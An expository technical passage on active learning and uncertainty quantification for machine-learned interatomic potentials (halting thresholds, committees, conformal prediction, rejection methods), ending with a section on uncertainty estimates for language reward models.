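Selecting points in batches can save DFT calculations. In the toy system from the previous sections, the training points are at −4 and 4. Suppose the simulation moves outwards through x = 5, 5.5 and 6. With a threshold of 1, the on-the-fly loop labels all three points, because each lies outside the range spanned by the ones before it. The batch method in *In operando active learning of interatomic interaction during large-scale simulations* (Hodapp and Shapeev, 2020) would label only x = 6. It selects the candidate with the highest extrapolation grade, updates the spanned volume and recomputes the grades of the others. The grade at x = 6 is 2.81. Adding that point to the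 set lowers the grades at 5 and 5.5 from 1.76 and 2.25 to 0.63 and 0.80, so neither needs a DFT calculation.

A batch can also combine candidates from many simulations. In *Small-Cell-Based Fast Active Learning of Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran 24 simulations of potassium in parallel, covering four temperatures and six degrees of stretching or compression. They pooled the candidates, removed redundant ones, ran DFT on the rest and refitted the potential. They repeated this until none of the 24 runs produced a new candidate.

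In batch methods, an extrapolating potential keeps moving the atoms while the program collects candidates, so these methods need a second, higher threshold at which the run stops.

### Two thresholds

GPUMD, a molecular dynamics program for graphics processors, has a command called *compute_extrapolation* that lets the user set two limits on the extrapolation grade, gamma_low and gamma_high. The program compares the largest grade in the configuration with these limits.

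| Largest grade | Action |
|---|---|
| Below gamma_low | Continue |
| From gamma_low to gamma_high | Save the configuration and continue |
| Above gamma_high | Save the configuration and stop |

The documentation's example sets the limits at 5 and 10, checks the grade every 10 steps and leaves at least 10 steps between routine saves. The default gamma_high is so large that the run practically never halts, so users who want halting need to set it themselves.

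Checking the uncertainty less often saves computing time, but a simulation can fail quickly. *Accurate Energy Barriers for Catalytic Reaction Pathways* (Schaaf, Fako and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of formate, a four-atom molecular fragment, on an indium oxide surface. After 78 femtoseconds, a bond to the hydrogen atom broke unphysically and that atom's uncertainty crossed the limit. With 1-femtosecond steps, a program that checked every 100 steps would have detected the failure 22 femtoseconds late.

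The lower limit avoids DFT calculations on configurations that the potential already handles well. The upper limit ends a run before its configurations become too unrealistic to be worth learning from. *Uncertainty estimation for molecular dynamics and sampling* (Imbalzano, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) notes that trajectories often become unstable very soon after they start to extrapolate. *Statistical methods for resolving poor uncertainty quantification in machine learning interatomic potentials* (Annevelink and Viswanathan, 2023) sets the upper limit at a force error of about 1 eV/Å, which it estimates would displace an atom by about a tenth of the distance to its nearest neighbour.

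After a stop, the program can resume the simulation from the same configuration or restart it from the beginning. The MLIP packages, which implement the extrapolation grade, restart it with the refitted potential. Training ends when a run finishes without crossing the upper limit. Meng and colleagues continued until no run crossed even the lower limit.

Both rules rely on the uncertainty score being right. Schaaf and colleagues used such a rule for the early stages of training, but checked the later stages directly against DFT. For example, when the potential predicted a stable structure, they required the DFT forces on it to be below 0.2 eV/Å. Such a check can reveal errors even when the uncertainty score is low.

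### Choosing the thresholds

A fixed threshold can become too high or too low during training, because refitting a Gaussian process's hyperparameters changes the size of its uncertainties. Xie and colleagues therefore call DFT when an uncertainty exceeds 1.5 times the average over the training set. If the average is 10 meV, the threshold is 15 meV. If refitting doubles all the uncertainties, the threshold rises to 30 meV and the same configurations trigger a call. A threshold fixed at 15 meV would then flag even typical training data, because the average uncertainty would be 20 meV.

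The multiple of 1.5 is still a choice, and such settings have no standard value. The gold study mostly used a relative threshold of 0.01 for calling DFT, while *Unbiased Atomistic Predictions of Crystal Dislocation Dynamics using Bayesian Force Fields* (2024) used 0.0001 with the same program. It also used a lower threshold, 0.00002, to decide which atoms to add to the training set after a call. If the threshold for calling DFT is too high, the program skips needed calculations and the potential remains unreliable.

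Annevelink and Viswanathan set the lower limit by fitting a standard distribution to the uncertainties on familiar data. If N points are to be checked, they place the limit where about one in N familiar points would exceed it by chance. With the distribution they expect for force errors, the limit for N = 1,000 is about four times the spread of a single force component. They tested such limits by replaying stored simulations of lithium and lithium–magnesium alloys. The limits selected training data about as well as the true errors would have.

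The exact threshold matters less when uncertainty rises abruptly. In the formate simulation, the hydrogen atom's uncertainty rose so sharply that many thresholds near the chosen 50 meV would have stopped the run at almost the same moment.

Podryabinkin and Shapeev measured how the threshold affects the number of DFT calculations. They simulated crystalline lithium at 300 K for 100 picoseconds, training the potential during the run. Force errors are in eV/Å.

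| Threshold for γ | DFT calculations | Typical force error | Largest force error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,712 | 0.015 | 0.13 |
| 1.1 | 1,958 | 0.016 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 873 | 0.016 | 0.13 |
| 11 | 397 | 0.016 | 0.31 |

At a threshold of 1, the program runs DFT even when a configuration would enlarge the spanned volume only slightly. Raising the threshold to 11 removed almost 90% of the DFT calculations and barely changed the typical error. The largest error more than doubled, but it also fluctuated across the lower thresholds, so part of the increase may be chance. Podryabinkin and Shapeev recommend a threshold between 2 and 11. The theoretical minimum was about 100 calculations, one for each parameter of the potential.

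### The lithium experiment

These runs at 300 K show how much DFT the loop needs, but not whether it prevents failures. Podryabinkin and Shapeev tested this on lithium at its melting temperature. With a fixed training set, the failure time (the point by which half the runs have failed) was about 15 picoseconds.

The study compared two ways of adding data. The first followed an earlier scheme and ran DFT at fixed intervals, here every 100 steps, whether or not the potential was extrapolating. The second ran DFT only when the extrapolation grade crossed the threshold.

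| Scheme | Simulated time | Extra DFT calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed training set | Half the runs failed by 15 ps | 0 |
| DFT every 100 steps | Half the runs failed by 150 ps | 1,500 |
| DFT when γ crosses the threshold | No failure in 0.5 μs | About 50 |

The triggered scheme needed only 5 DFT calculations in its first 150 picoseconds, compared with 1,500 at fixed intervals. Over the whole test it ran DFT about once every 10 nanoseconds, 100,000 times less often than the fixed-interval scheme. Most of the configurations labelled at fixed intervals were probably ordinary ones that improved the potential little, and a run could still reach configurations unlike the training data between two calculations.

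The comparison favours the fixed intervals in one respect, because Podryabinkin and Shapeev left out the many fixed-interval runs that failed within the first 5 picoseconds. However, the earlier scheme used an interval of 30 steps, which should be more reliable but would have needed about 5,000 calculations for 150 picoseconds.

They reached 0.5 microseconds by running many copies of the system in parallel and adding up the times. If failures occur at a constant rate, a test of this length with no failures implies with 95% confidence that the failure time is above about 0.12 microseconds. This lower bound is nearly 8,000 times the failure time with the fixed training set, but far below their estimate of three centuries for true DFT forces. The simulation was also small and covered only one element.

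In another run, they took a potential trained on the crystal at 450 K and started a simulation at 900 K. The program had no information about the temperature change. The crystal melted after about 200 femtoseconds, and most of the new DFT calculations came in the next 100. After that, the program called DFT only occasionally. The final training set contained 24 crystalline configurations and 76 that were partly or fully liquid. Training on the liquid made the potential less accurate for the crystal. In the earlier tests at three temperatures, the potential trained on the 900 K data had a force error of 0.030 eV/Å at 300 K, nearly twice that of the potential trained at 300 K.

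### Training in a small simulation, then running a large one

Many users run the loop only during training and then simulate with a fixed potential. Vandermause and colleagues did this for silver iodide, a solid in which silver ions start to move freely above 420 K. The training run simulated 48 atoms for 15 picoseconds, with temperature increases at 5 and 10 picoseconds. DFT ran 39 times, and each time FLARE added the 10 most uncertain atoms to its training set.

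The team then converted the potential into fast lookup tables and simulated 10,976 atoms for a nanosecond at each of ten temperatures. The silver ions became mobile between 400 and 450 K, which agrees with experiments. The energy barrier for their movement was 0.107 eV, compared with 0.114 eV in DFT simulations and 0.093 eV in experiments.

These large simulations could not halt when uncertainty was high, because the tables gave forces without uncertainties. They also went beyond the training run, which covered only the high-temperature crystal structure. Below the transition, the potential correctly produced a different structure, but its height-to-width ratio was 1.46 instead of the measured 1.63. Xie and colleagues later made the uncertainties fast to compute as well, so that large simulations can keep checking them and halt when needed.

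### Labelling only the uncertain region

When a large simulation halts, DFT cannot handle the whole configuration. Hodapp and Shapeev dealt with this problem in a study of tungsten. They used about 5,700 atoms to simulate a dislocation, a line along which the rows of atoms in a crystal are out of place. Metals bend permanently when such lines move. DFT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, so one calculation on the whole simulation would take about 75,000 times as long as one on 135 atoms.

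The program computed the extrapolation grade only for atoms around the dislocation, and cut out that region when the grade was too high. DFT for crystals treats its input as a block that repeats in all directions, so a plain cut would put the atoms at the edges in unrealistic surroundings. Hodapp and Shapeev instead fitted mirrored copies of the region together so that the edges matched, and took a repeating block of 135 atoms from the result. This largely avoids the unrealistic surfaces that clusters cut out in vacuum have.

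The block contains two dislocations that are unrealistically close together. This matters little because the potential learns how an atom interacts with neighbours within a few ångströms. The large simulation accounts for effects over longer distances.

With a lower limit of 1.1 and an upper limit of 10, the potential needed 40 DFT calculations to find the relaxed structure of the dislocation. With a lower limit of 2, it needed 22 calculations to find the energy barrier to moving the dislocation. In a third simulation, Hodapp and Shapeev increased the stress on the crystal in small steps until the dislocation moved, at about 2.29 gigapascals. Earlier DFT studies gave values from 1.71 to 2.8.

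These earlier values vary too much to confirm the result, and a DFT calculation at full scale was impossible. Hodapp and Shapeev therefore repeated the procedure with a simple empirical potential in place of DFT, which let them compute the exact answer for the large system. The learned potential gave 0.904 gigapascals, about 7% below the exact answer of 0.970.

### Continuing with a cruder potential

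Some simulations can continue safely without a halt. Imbalzano and colleagues start from a baseline, a simple potential that is inaccurate but stable, and train a committee to predict the difference between the baseline and DFT. During the simulation, they reduce this correction as the committee's uncertainty σ grows:

U = V_b + [σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ²)] · V_δ

Here V_b is the baseline energy, V_δ is the committee's average correction, and σ_b is the baseline's typical error. The formula weights the baseline and the corrected potential by the inverse of their squared errors, which is the standard way to combine two estimates. The simulation uses 90% of the correction when σ is a third of σ_b, half when the two are equal, and 10% when σ is three times σ_b.

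The weight on the correction changes gradually, so the user does not have to choose a threshold. In a version that weights each atom separately, an unexpected reaction reduces the correction only where it occurs. A weight that stays low indicates that the simulation often leaves the training data and the potential needs more training.

The method needs a baseline that remains stable where the learned potential fails. It also needs correctly scaled uncertainties, so Imbalzano and colleagues first rescale the spread of the committee's predictions to match its actual errors. While the learned potential's weight is low, the results are only as accurate as the baseline, so the simulation can continue through an unfamiliar event but may describe it badly.

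### Seeking out uncertain configurations

The on-the-fly loop can learn only from configurations the simulation reaches. At ordinary temperatures, atoms spend nearly all their time near stable arrangements and rarely cross the barriers between them. In a test of 112 materials described by Chepkasov and colleagues, the potentials had very small average errors but got rare events qualitatively wrong in about 9% of the materials. In copper iodide, for example, the potential had not learned a defect that forms spontaneously.

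Kulichenko, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-driven dynamics for active learning of interatomic potentials*, deliberately push the simulation towards uncertain configurations. They add an artificial term to the energy:

E_bias = A[e^(−ρ²/2B²) − 1]

Here ρ is the standard deviation of the energy across a committee of eight potentials, divided by the square root of the number of atoms. The constants A and B set the strength and the width of the effect. The term is zero when the potentials agree and approaches −A when they disagree strongly. Disagreement therefore lowers the energy, which drives the atoms towards configurations where the potentials disagree.

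For glycine, a small amino acid, Kulichenko and colleagues set A to 15.4 and B to 0.12, in units based on kilocalories per mole. Near the most stable shape, ρ is about 0.024 and the term is −0.3. A run halts for a DFT calculation when ρ reaches 0.35, where the term is −15.2. This drop of about 15 is several times the energy barriers of 2.5 to 3.5 between glycine's shapes. They switched on the term only in the 15th round of training, because an early potential is unstable and the extra push could drive the simulation into unphysical configurations.

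From about the 20th round, ordinary simulations at 350 K almost never reached the halting threshold within their 200-picosecond limit. Simulations with the extra term kept finding uncertain configurations until the final round. Simulations at 1,000 K also found uncertain configurations quickly, but they tended to skip the low-energy shapes that matter at normal temperatures.

The team's other test was on acetylacetone, a molecule in which a proton can jump from one oxygen atom to another. For half a nanosecond of simulation, Chepkasov and colleagues report 90 reactive events at 350 K with the extra energy term, none at 350 K without it, and 48 in an ordinary simulation at 620 K. The 90 events provide training data for the reaction, but they do not show how often it occurs in reality, because the extra term makes it more frequent. Measuring the true rate requires a separate simulation without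 the term.

### What a halt costs

If the program restarts from the beginning after each halt, it loses the whole trajectory, which makes slow events the hardest to observe. If an event takes 500 picoseconds to occur and half of the remaining runs halt in every 100 picoseconds, only one run in 32 will last long enough to reach it.

Discarding halted runs also biases the results when the event being studied triggers the halt. In the silicon carbide simulations by Xie and colleagues, the uncertainty crossed the threshold just as the crystal changed to its high-pressure structure. Their program ran DFT, retrained the potential and resumed the simulation, which then completed the change. A user who discarded every halted run would have kept only the runs in which the crystal did not change, and might have concluded that it was stable.

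Resuming from the same point avoids this bias, but each refit changes the potential, so different parts of the trajectory follow different energies. Podryabinkin and Shapeev give an example from searches for stable structures. If a refit raises the energy of the current configuration, its neighbours on the path will appear higher still, and the program may wrongly classify an ordinary point as stable. Users can repeat the search with the final potential, or judge stability by the forces alone.

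For averages over a trajectory, Imbalzano and colleagues propose giving each configuration a new weight:

w = e^(−(V_new − V_old)/k_BT)

Here V_old is the energy under the potential that produced the configuration, V_new is the energy under the latest one, and k_BT is the thermal energy. If the new potential gives a configuration an energy k_BT higher than the old one did, the configuration keeps 0.37 of its original weight. The correction works well only if the potentials are similar. If the energy differences are normally distributed with a standard deviation of k_BT, the effective sample size is about 37% of the original number of configurations. With a standard deviation of 3 k_BT, it is about 0.01%. The differences grow with system size, so for large systems Imbalzano and colleagues recommend an approximate formula that is less sensitive to them. Neither formula corrects the timing of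 events.

Relabelling also makes the training set less representative of what the simulation normally visits, because halts are designed to select unusual configurations. Chepkasov and colleagues report at least one case in which randomly chosen configurations produced a better potential than actively selected ones. They also describe a study of carbon in which a search for diverse structures collected too many distorted ones. The researchers corrected this by drawing 20% of the training set from ordinary simulations near the stable structure.

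## How reliable the signals are, and when to reject a prediction

A simulation that halts or calls DFT based on an uncertainty score needs that score to be reliable, but the score can fail in three separate ways. It can rank predictions in the wrong order, so that worse ones look safer. It can misstate the size of the errors, and it can misclassify predictions as usable or unusable. The table shows invented numbers for five configurations and three scores, all in meV/Å, for a user who tolerates force errors up to 100 meV/Å.

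| Actual error | Score that ranks correctly | Score that is right on average | Score that divides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 148 | 30 |
| 40 | 4 | 148 | 10 |
| 80 | 8 | 148 | 20 |
| 200 | 20 | 148 | 900 |
| 400 | 40 | 148 | 700 |

The score that ranks the predictions correctly is ten times too small, so with a threshold of 100 the program would accept all five, including the two bad ones. The score that is right on average always equals the mean error, which is above the threshold, so the program would reject all five. With the score that separates usable predictions from bad ones, the program would accept exactly the three usable ones, although the score's values are wrong and so is its ranking within each group. Lowering the threshold to 10 would make the first score separate them correctly too, but the user needs some configurations with known errors to find that threshold.

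In the tungsten tests by Shuang and colleagues, the committee trained on crystals and spheres ranked the force errors well, even though it missed almost all the unfamiliar configurations. The extrapolation grade ranked the errors less well. Even with a more uniform training set and the most accurate potential, both methods accepted some individual atoms with force errors of up to 1 eV/Å and flagged others with errors of only 0.05 eV/Å.

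### Committees that agree on a wrong answer

Disagreement between ensemble members measures error well only if they make different mistakes. Lu, Ghiringhelli and colleagues (2023), in *On the Uncertainty Estimates of Equivariant-Neural-Network-Ensembles Interatomic Potentials*, tested this with 30 networks trained on liquid silicon. On 1,000 new liquid configurations, the errors of any two members had an average correlation of 0.85. The team then trained eight such ensembles on different subsets of the liquid data, and the correlation was still 0.88.

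A short calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each member's errors have typical size s and average out to zero over the test set, and any two members' errors have correlation ρ. For M members,

typical error of the committee's average = s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

typical spread of the members = s√(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.85 and M = 30, the average is off by about 0.92s while the spread is only 0.39s, so the spread understates the error by a factor of 2.4. This factor stays at 2.4 as M grows. If the errors were independent, the average would be off by only 0.18s and the spread would overstate the error.

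Lu and colleagues found larger gaps between the error and the spread outside the liquid. On eight crystal structures of silicon, the errors reached about five times the spread, and the committee predicted the wrong structure to be the most stable. Multiplying the spread by a constant could not make it match the error, because the spread changed by more than a factor of two as the atoms around a vacancy (a missing atom) settled into place, while the error stayed near 1 eV.

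A threshold on the spread, set at the largest value seen in the liquid (about 2 meV per atom), would have triggered retraining for all the solid structures in the study. It would therefore have detected a departure from the liquid, but it could not tell good predictions from bad ones among the solids. The face-centred cubic and hexagonal close-packed structures both had spreads of about 2 meV per atom, yet the potential was accurate for the cubic structure and wrongly predicted the hexagonal one to be less stable.

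Disagreement can also stop growing while the error is still rising. Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, built committees of 100 networks for carbon by varying the starting parameters, resampling the training data, switching off random parts of a network, or saving one network at different points in its training. They then stretched and compressed diamond, graphite and graphene (a single layer of graphite) well beyond the training data. With all four methods, disagreement rose at first, though more slowly than the error, and then levelled off or fell while the error kept growing.

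The cause of this overconfidence is still unclear. Kurniawan and colleagues suspected the networks' activation function, which flattens out for large inputs and could push all the members towards similar outputs. The function had flattened out in strongly compressed graphene, but also near the normal atomic spacing, inside the training data, so this cannot be the whole explanation. SchNet, a second type of network, was also overconfident outside its training data, and the disagreement between its predictions levelled off in some cases. Switching off a larger share of the network widened the disagreement, but with 80% switched off, the network could no longer learn the shape of the energy curve.

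A program that checks every step may still catch the initial rise in disagreement if its threshold is below the peak. One that checks rarely, or scores a stored collection of structures, may miss the rise and evaluate a configuration where disagreement has already fallen.

### Potentials of the wrong form

A third cause of false agreement, misspecification, remains even with unlimited data. A potential is misspecified if no choice of its parameters can reproduce all the training data. Suppose the true energy is x², the potential can only take the form θx, and half the training points are at x = 1 and half at x = 2. The best fit is θ = 1.8, which predicts 1.8 at x = 1, where the true value is 1. All committee members trained on these data arrive at θ = 1.8, so they all make the same wrong prediction.

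Bayesian methods have the same weakness, as Perez, Subramanyam and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Misspecified Machine Learned Interatomic Potentials*, explain. After N training points, standard Bayesian inference gives the parameters θ a probability proportional to

π₀(θ) · e^(−Nσ²(θ)/ε²)

where π₀ is the probability before training, σ²(θ) is the average squared error on the training data, and ε is the noise in the reference values. As N grows, this probability concentrates on the best fit, even if the best fit is poor. The stated uncertainty in θ therefore shrinks towards zero, while the error at x = 1 stays at 0.8.

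Perez and colleagues instead find, for each training point, the best parameters among those that reproduce that point exactly. They then treat the whole range of these parameters as plausible. In the example, the point at x = 1 requires θ = 1 and the point at x = 2 requires θ = 2, so θ can be anything from 1 to 2. At x = 1.5, between the training points, the predictions run from 1.5 to 3, which includes the true value of 2.25. At x = 3, beyond the training points, they run from 3 to 6, which does not include the true value of 9.

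In tests on tungsten, the ranges contained the DFT value for every material property the team checked. The training set was deliberately very varied, which limits extrapolation. The method also assumes that the reference values have almost no noise, which is reasonable for DFT but not for human comparisons of responses.

### A classifier trained on known errors

*Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Mehdi, Cho and Isayev, 2026) presents PROBE, a method that predicts whether a potential's error is above or below a limit, without estimating its size. A small network takes the numbers that a trained potential computes internally for each atom and turns them into a probability that the energy prediction is unreliable. The method leaves the potential unchanged and adds less than 1% to the computing time.

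The main test used AIMNet2, a potential for molecules. Mehdi and colleagues compared its predictions with DFT on the training molecules and labeled each prediction by whether its error was below the median, 1.64 kcal/mol. They trained PROBE on these labels and tested it on 3.76 million other molecules, 60% of which had errors below that value.

For comparison, they trained a committee of four AIMNet2 models on the same data and adjusted the models' disagreement for molecule size. The rank correlation between disagreement and actual error was 0.229, where 1 means both put the molecules in the same order and 0 means no relation. They then labelled as unreliable the half of the molecules with the most disagreement.

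| Method | Share of molecules judged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "reliable" | 100% | 60.0% |
| Committee of four | 100% | 57.6% |
| PROBE, all verdicts | 100% | 71.6% |
| PROBE, at least 70% confident | 54.0% | 83.2% |
| PROBE, at least 90% confident | 23.9% | 93.2% |
| PROBE, at least 99% confident | 10.8% | 97.9% |

The comparison puts the committee at a disadvantage. A higher threshold could have raised its accuracy to at least 60%, the score from calling every molecule reliable, and PROBE learned from millions of known errors while the committee used none. Disagreement does contain some information, since splitting the molecules in half at random would give only 50% correct verdicts. But a rank correlation of 0.229 is weak regardless of the threshold.

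The 23.9% includes confident verdicts of "unreliable" as well as "reliable", so it is not the share of predictions a user would accept. The published scores imply that about two-thirds of these verdicts were "reliable", so a user who accepted only those would keep roughly 16% of the molecules. A user who accepted every molecule that PROBE labelled reliable, however weakly, would keep about 63%, but about a quarter of those would have errors above the limit. These would make up about 39% of all the unreliable predictions.

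The threshold for rejecting a prediction should depend on how bad a mistake would be. If acting on a bad prediction is 20 times as bad as running a DFT calculation, it is worth running DFT whenever the probability of a bad prediction is above 5%. This rule needs calibrated probabilities, and PROBE's were fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.039.

PROBE did better on a second potential, MACE-OFF23, where 80.5% of its verdicts on about 50,000 molecules were correct. But Mehdi and colleagues tested it only on energies, while a simulation moves atoms according to forces. They also did not test it on kinds of chemistry deliberately left out of training, where they expect it to do worse. The results show that PROBE can sort reliable predictions from unreliable ones for fairly familiar molecules, but they don't show that it can detect when a simulation leaves the training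 domain.

### Recalibration and conformal prediction

Labelled data can correct a score that ranks well but has the wrong scale. In the opening example, multiplying the ranking score by 10 makes it exact. Real errors scatter, so users usually choose a factor that makes the stated uncertainties match the actual errors on average.

Conformal prediction chooses the factor in a way that comes with a guarantee. For 90% intervals, it works as follows:

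1. Take n configurations with known DFT values that were not used for training.
2. For each one, divide the actual error by the stated uncertainty.
3. Sort these ratios from smallest to largest, and call the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up, q.
4. For a new prediction with uncertainty σ, give the interval from qσ below the prediction to qσ above it.

With 99 configurations, q is the 90th smallest ratio. If q is 2.5, a force with a stated uncertainty of 20 meV/Å gets an interval of ±50 meV/Å. The new configuration's ratio is unknown, but if it is equally likely to fall at any position among the 100 ratios, it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the interval contains the DFT value.

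This argument holds even if the potential is inaccurate or the score is poor, but it requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 99 known configurations and the new one would not change how probable the data are. Random draws from a single source are exchangeable, but configurations from a simulation of a melting crystal are not, because the later ones differ systematically from the earlier ones. If Lu and colleagues had calibrated their committee on liquid silicon, the guarantee would not have applied to the crystals. Training a policy against a reward model also breaks exchangeability, because each update changes the responses being scored.

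Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all cases. If the intervals contain the true value for 95% of ordinary configurations but only 45% of unusual ones, and one configuration in ten is unusual, the overall rate is 90%. A halting rule depends mainly on the unusual ones. Conformal prediction also doesn't fix a bad ranking, because it multiplies every uncertainty by the same factor.

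Mehdi and colleagues consider conformal prediction one of the few practical methods for very large potentials, because it needs no retraining. Chepkasov and colleagues regard reliable calibration as largely unsolved for unlabelled candidates, the configurations on which a program has to decide whether to call DFT.

### Rejecting when no potential is good enough

Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Active rejection enables reliable generalization of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials*, use rejection to build a training set. They wanted labels from r²SCAN, a more accurate and more expensive form of DFT, for millions of structures. Several pretrained potentials, which they call teachers, can imitate r²SCAN, but each is wrong on different structures. Their method, Adaptive Multi-Teacher Routing, decides for each structure which teacher to trust, if any:

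1. Five teachers each predict the energy and forces.
2. A classifier estimates the probability that each teacher's prediction is acceptable, meaning an energy error below 0.1 eV per atom and no force error of 1 eV/Å or more.
3. The program picks the teacher with the highest probability.
4. If that probability is at least τ, the prediction becomes the structure's label. Otherwise, the structure goes into a reject pool without a label.

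The classifier was trained on about 18,000 structures labelled with r²SCAN calculations. Its inputs describe the structure, identify the teacher and measure how much the teachers disagree, so it can learn how much weight to give disagreement. Luo and colleagues chose τ on part of the labelled data to reach a target precision, the share of accepted predictions that are truly acceptable, and kept it fixed. A final check rejects structures that have both a probability below 0.45 and strong disagreement over the forces.

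The number of teachers affected both coverage and precision. The last column follows from the published figures.

| Teachers | Coverage | Precision | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5% | 90.2% | about 1,400 |
| 3 | 79.7% | 91.4% | about 1,230 |
| 5 | 77.4% | 92.8% | about 1,000 |
| 8 | 79.7% | 90.9% | about 1,300 |

Five teachers did better than eight partly because they rejected more structures. Eight teachers produced about 110 more correct labels than five, but also about 300 more wrong ones. But eight also did worse than three at the same coverage. Luo and colleagues think the weaker teachers add noise to the disagreement measures. "Acceptable" is also a loose standard here, because a force error of 1 eV/Å is about where Annevelink and Viswanathan would stop a simulation.

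When the team applied the method to 7.7 million unlabelled structures, it accepted only 38%, and the rate varied from about 18% to over 90% between parts of the collection. One likely reason is that Luo and colleagues had chosen the labelled structures to cover many elements and avoid near-duplicates, rather than sampling at random. The lower rate may be an appropriate response to harder structures, but the 92.8% precision may not hold for them.

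A small potential pretrained on the accepted labels did much better than one trained without them. On 2,000 new structures, its energy error was 0.074 eV per atom, compared with 1.634 for the other potential. Its simulation of a magnesium–silicon compound at 300 K also stayed stable, while the other potential's simulation collapsed and reached 44,724 K. These results support using teacher labels but do not show how much rejection helped, because no control potential used teacher labels without rejection. The controls used the structures' original, less accurate labels.

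### Missing and false energy minima

Rejection can only help with configurations that a person or program examines. In *Accelerating the Training and Improving the Reliability of Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, Kang, Purcell and colleagues (2024) tested potentials on 112 materials, and 10 of the potentials (about 9%) got rare events wrong. They had trained each potential on configurations drawn at random from DFT simulations. All had test errors below 1 meV per atom for energies and 0.01 eV/Å for forces, and the errors of the 10 that failed were similar to the rest.

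Kang and colleagues' first potential for copper iodide missed a spontaneous defect because it lacked the corresponding energy minimum. In DFT simulations at 300 K, the defect forms only occasionally, and in one run it took more than 35 picoseconds to appear. The team trained the potential on a DFT run without a defect, and no defects formed when they used it in 30 simulations of a nanosecond each. This matters because the defects reduce the material's thermal conductivity by a factor of 3.5.

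In silver gallium selenide (AgGaSe₂), the potential had a minimum that does not exist in DFT. One simulation ran normally for 480 picoseconds before moving into this false minimum, so a shorter test would have missed it.

The team corrected both potentials with active learning. They used disagreement among six potentials to select new configurations, but also limited the predicted energy to avoid unphysical configurations. A configuration whose uncertainty is two standard deviations above the test average has a 50% chance of selection. If its energy is also 1.8 standard deviations above average, the chance falls to 10%. The copper iodide potential had the correct minimum after five rounds, although nobody had given the program any information about the defect.

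The AgGaSe₂ potential improved only in rounds where a simulation happened to enter the false minimum. This occurred when the team selected configurations by force disagreement, but never in the runs that used energy disagreement or a measure of unusual atomic motion, so the potentials from those runs were not corrected. Their test errors still fell smoothly, while the corrected potential's test error jumped, though it stayed below 0.5 meV per atom. A user who compared only test errors would have chosen a potential that probably still had the false minimum.

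### Bias from active data selection

Active learning also makes test errors harder to interpret. The usual estimate of a model's error assumes that the test data come from the same distribution as the cases where the model will be used, and active learning deliberately breaks this assumption. Chepkasov and colleagues call the resulting distortion active-learning bias and warn that it can make a potential appear to generalise better than it does.

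Suppose a simulation spends 99% of its time in ordinary configurations, where the force error is 10 meV/Å, and 1% in unusual ones, where the error is 100 meV/Å. The average error is 10.9 meV/Å. A test set taken from halted runs, with equal numbers of each kind, would have an average error of 55 meV/Å. After retraining on the unusual configurations, their error might fall to 20 meV/Å while the ordinary error rises to 15 meV/Å. The average error on the test set would then fall from 55 to 17.5 meV/Å, although the average error in the simulation would rise from 10.9 to about 15 meV/Å.

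The same problem affects conformal prediction, because configurations that triggered a halt are not exchangeable with ordinary ones. To avoid it, users can draw configurations at random from the simulations they care about, label them with DFT and keep them out of training. If the potential itself generated those simulations, the sample can still miss configurations that the potential fails to reach. The first copper iodide potential never formed the defect, so no sample from its simulations would have contained it.

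## Measuring a reward model's uncertainty

A standard reward model scores every response, even nonsense, without indicating how reliable the score is. Researchers have tried to add an uncertainty estimate using committees, a Bayesian variance from a model's last layer, and Gaussian processes, which are similar to the methods used for potentials. Some of these estimates mean something different for reward models, because reward models usually learn from comparisons rather than from energies and forces, as potentials do.

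### Committees of reward models

A committee of reward models estimates uncertainty as it does in simulation, from the spread of its members' outputs. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, ran an early test of this method on summaries of Reddit posts. They copied one pretrained language model several times, gave each copy a new random output layer, and fine-tuned each copy on a random half of the human comparisons.

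They then used the committee to choose which comparisons to label, repeatedly drawing 16 at random and picking the one on which the members disagreed most. After 4,096 labels, the resulting reward model was no more accurate than one trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels drawn from a reward model trained on all the data, so that they knew the true probability of each preference. The rank correlation between the committee's disagreement and its error was about 0.25 with 3 members and 0.36 with 42. The committee's average predictions were well calibrated, but its disagreement poorly predicted where more labels would help.

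Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained model. Tests of potentials offer some support for this. Lysogorskiy and colleagues tested three potentials that started from independent random parameters, and the rank correlation between their disagreement and the force errors was 0.72 on familiar data and 0.85 on unfamiliar data. However, the committee of potentials that Mehdi and colleagues tested ranked errors poorly, so disagreement can be a weak signal of error in simulation too.

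Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested the effect of pretraining directly. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. For a given task and size, the 25 reward models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time on two of the three tasks. Models that shared their pretraining had the same top-scoring response more often.

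Different pretraining therefore makes a committee more sensitive to unfamiliar responses, but Eisenstein and colleagues still found errors that all the members shared.

Pretraining several large models is expensive, so the members of most later committees share more of the network. One version keeps the language model fixed and trains several small output networks, called heads, on its embedding (the list of numbers it computes for a prompt and response). Another uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to a fixed network. A rank-16 adapter for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 131,000 parameters, while the layer itself has 16.8 million.

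Heads on a fixed embedding differ only in how they map it to a score. If a strange response and an ordinary one have nearly the same embedding, each head will give them nearly the same score, so the spread between heads will not distinguish them. Uncertainty estimates based on the last hidden layer of a potential carry the same risk.

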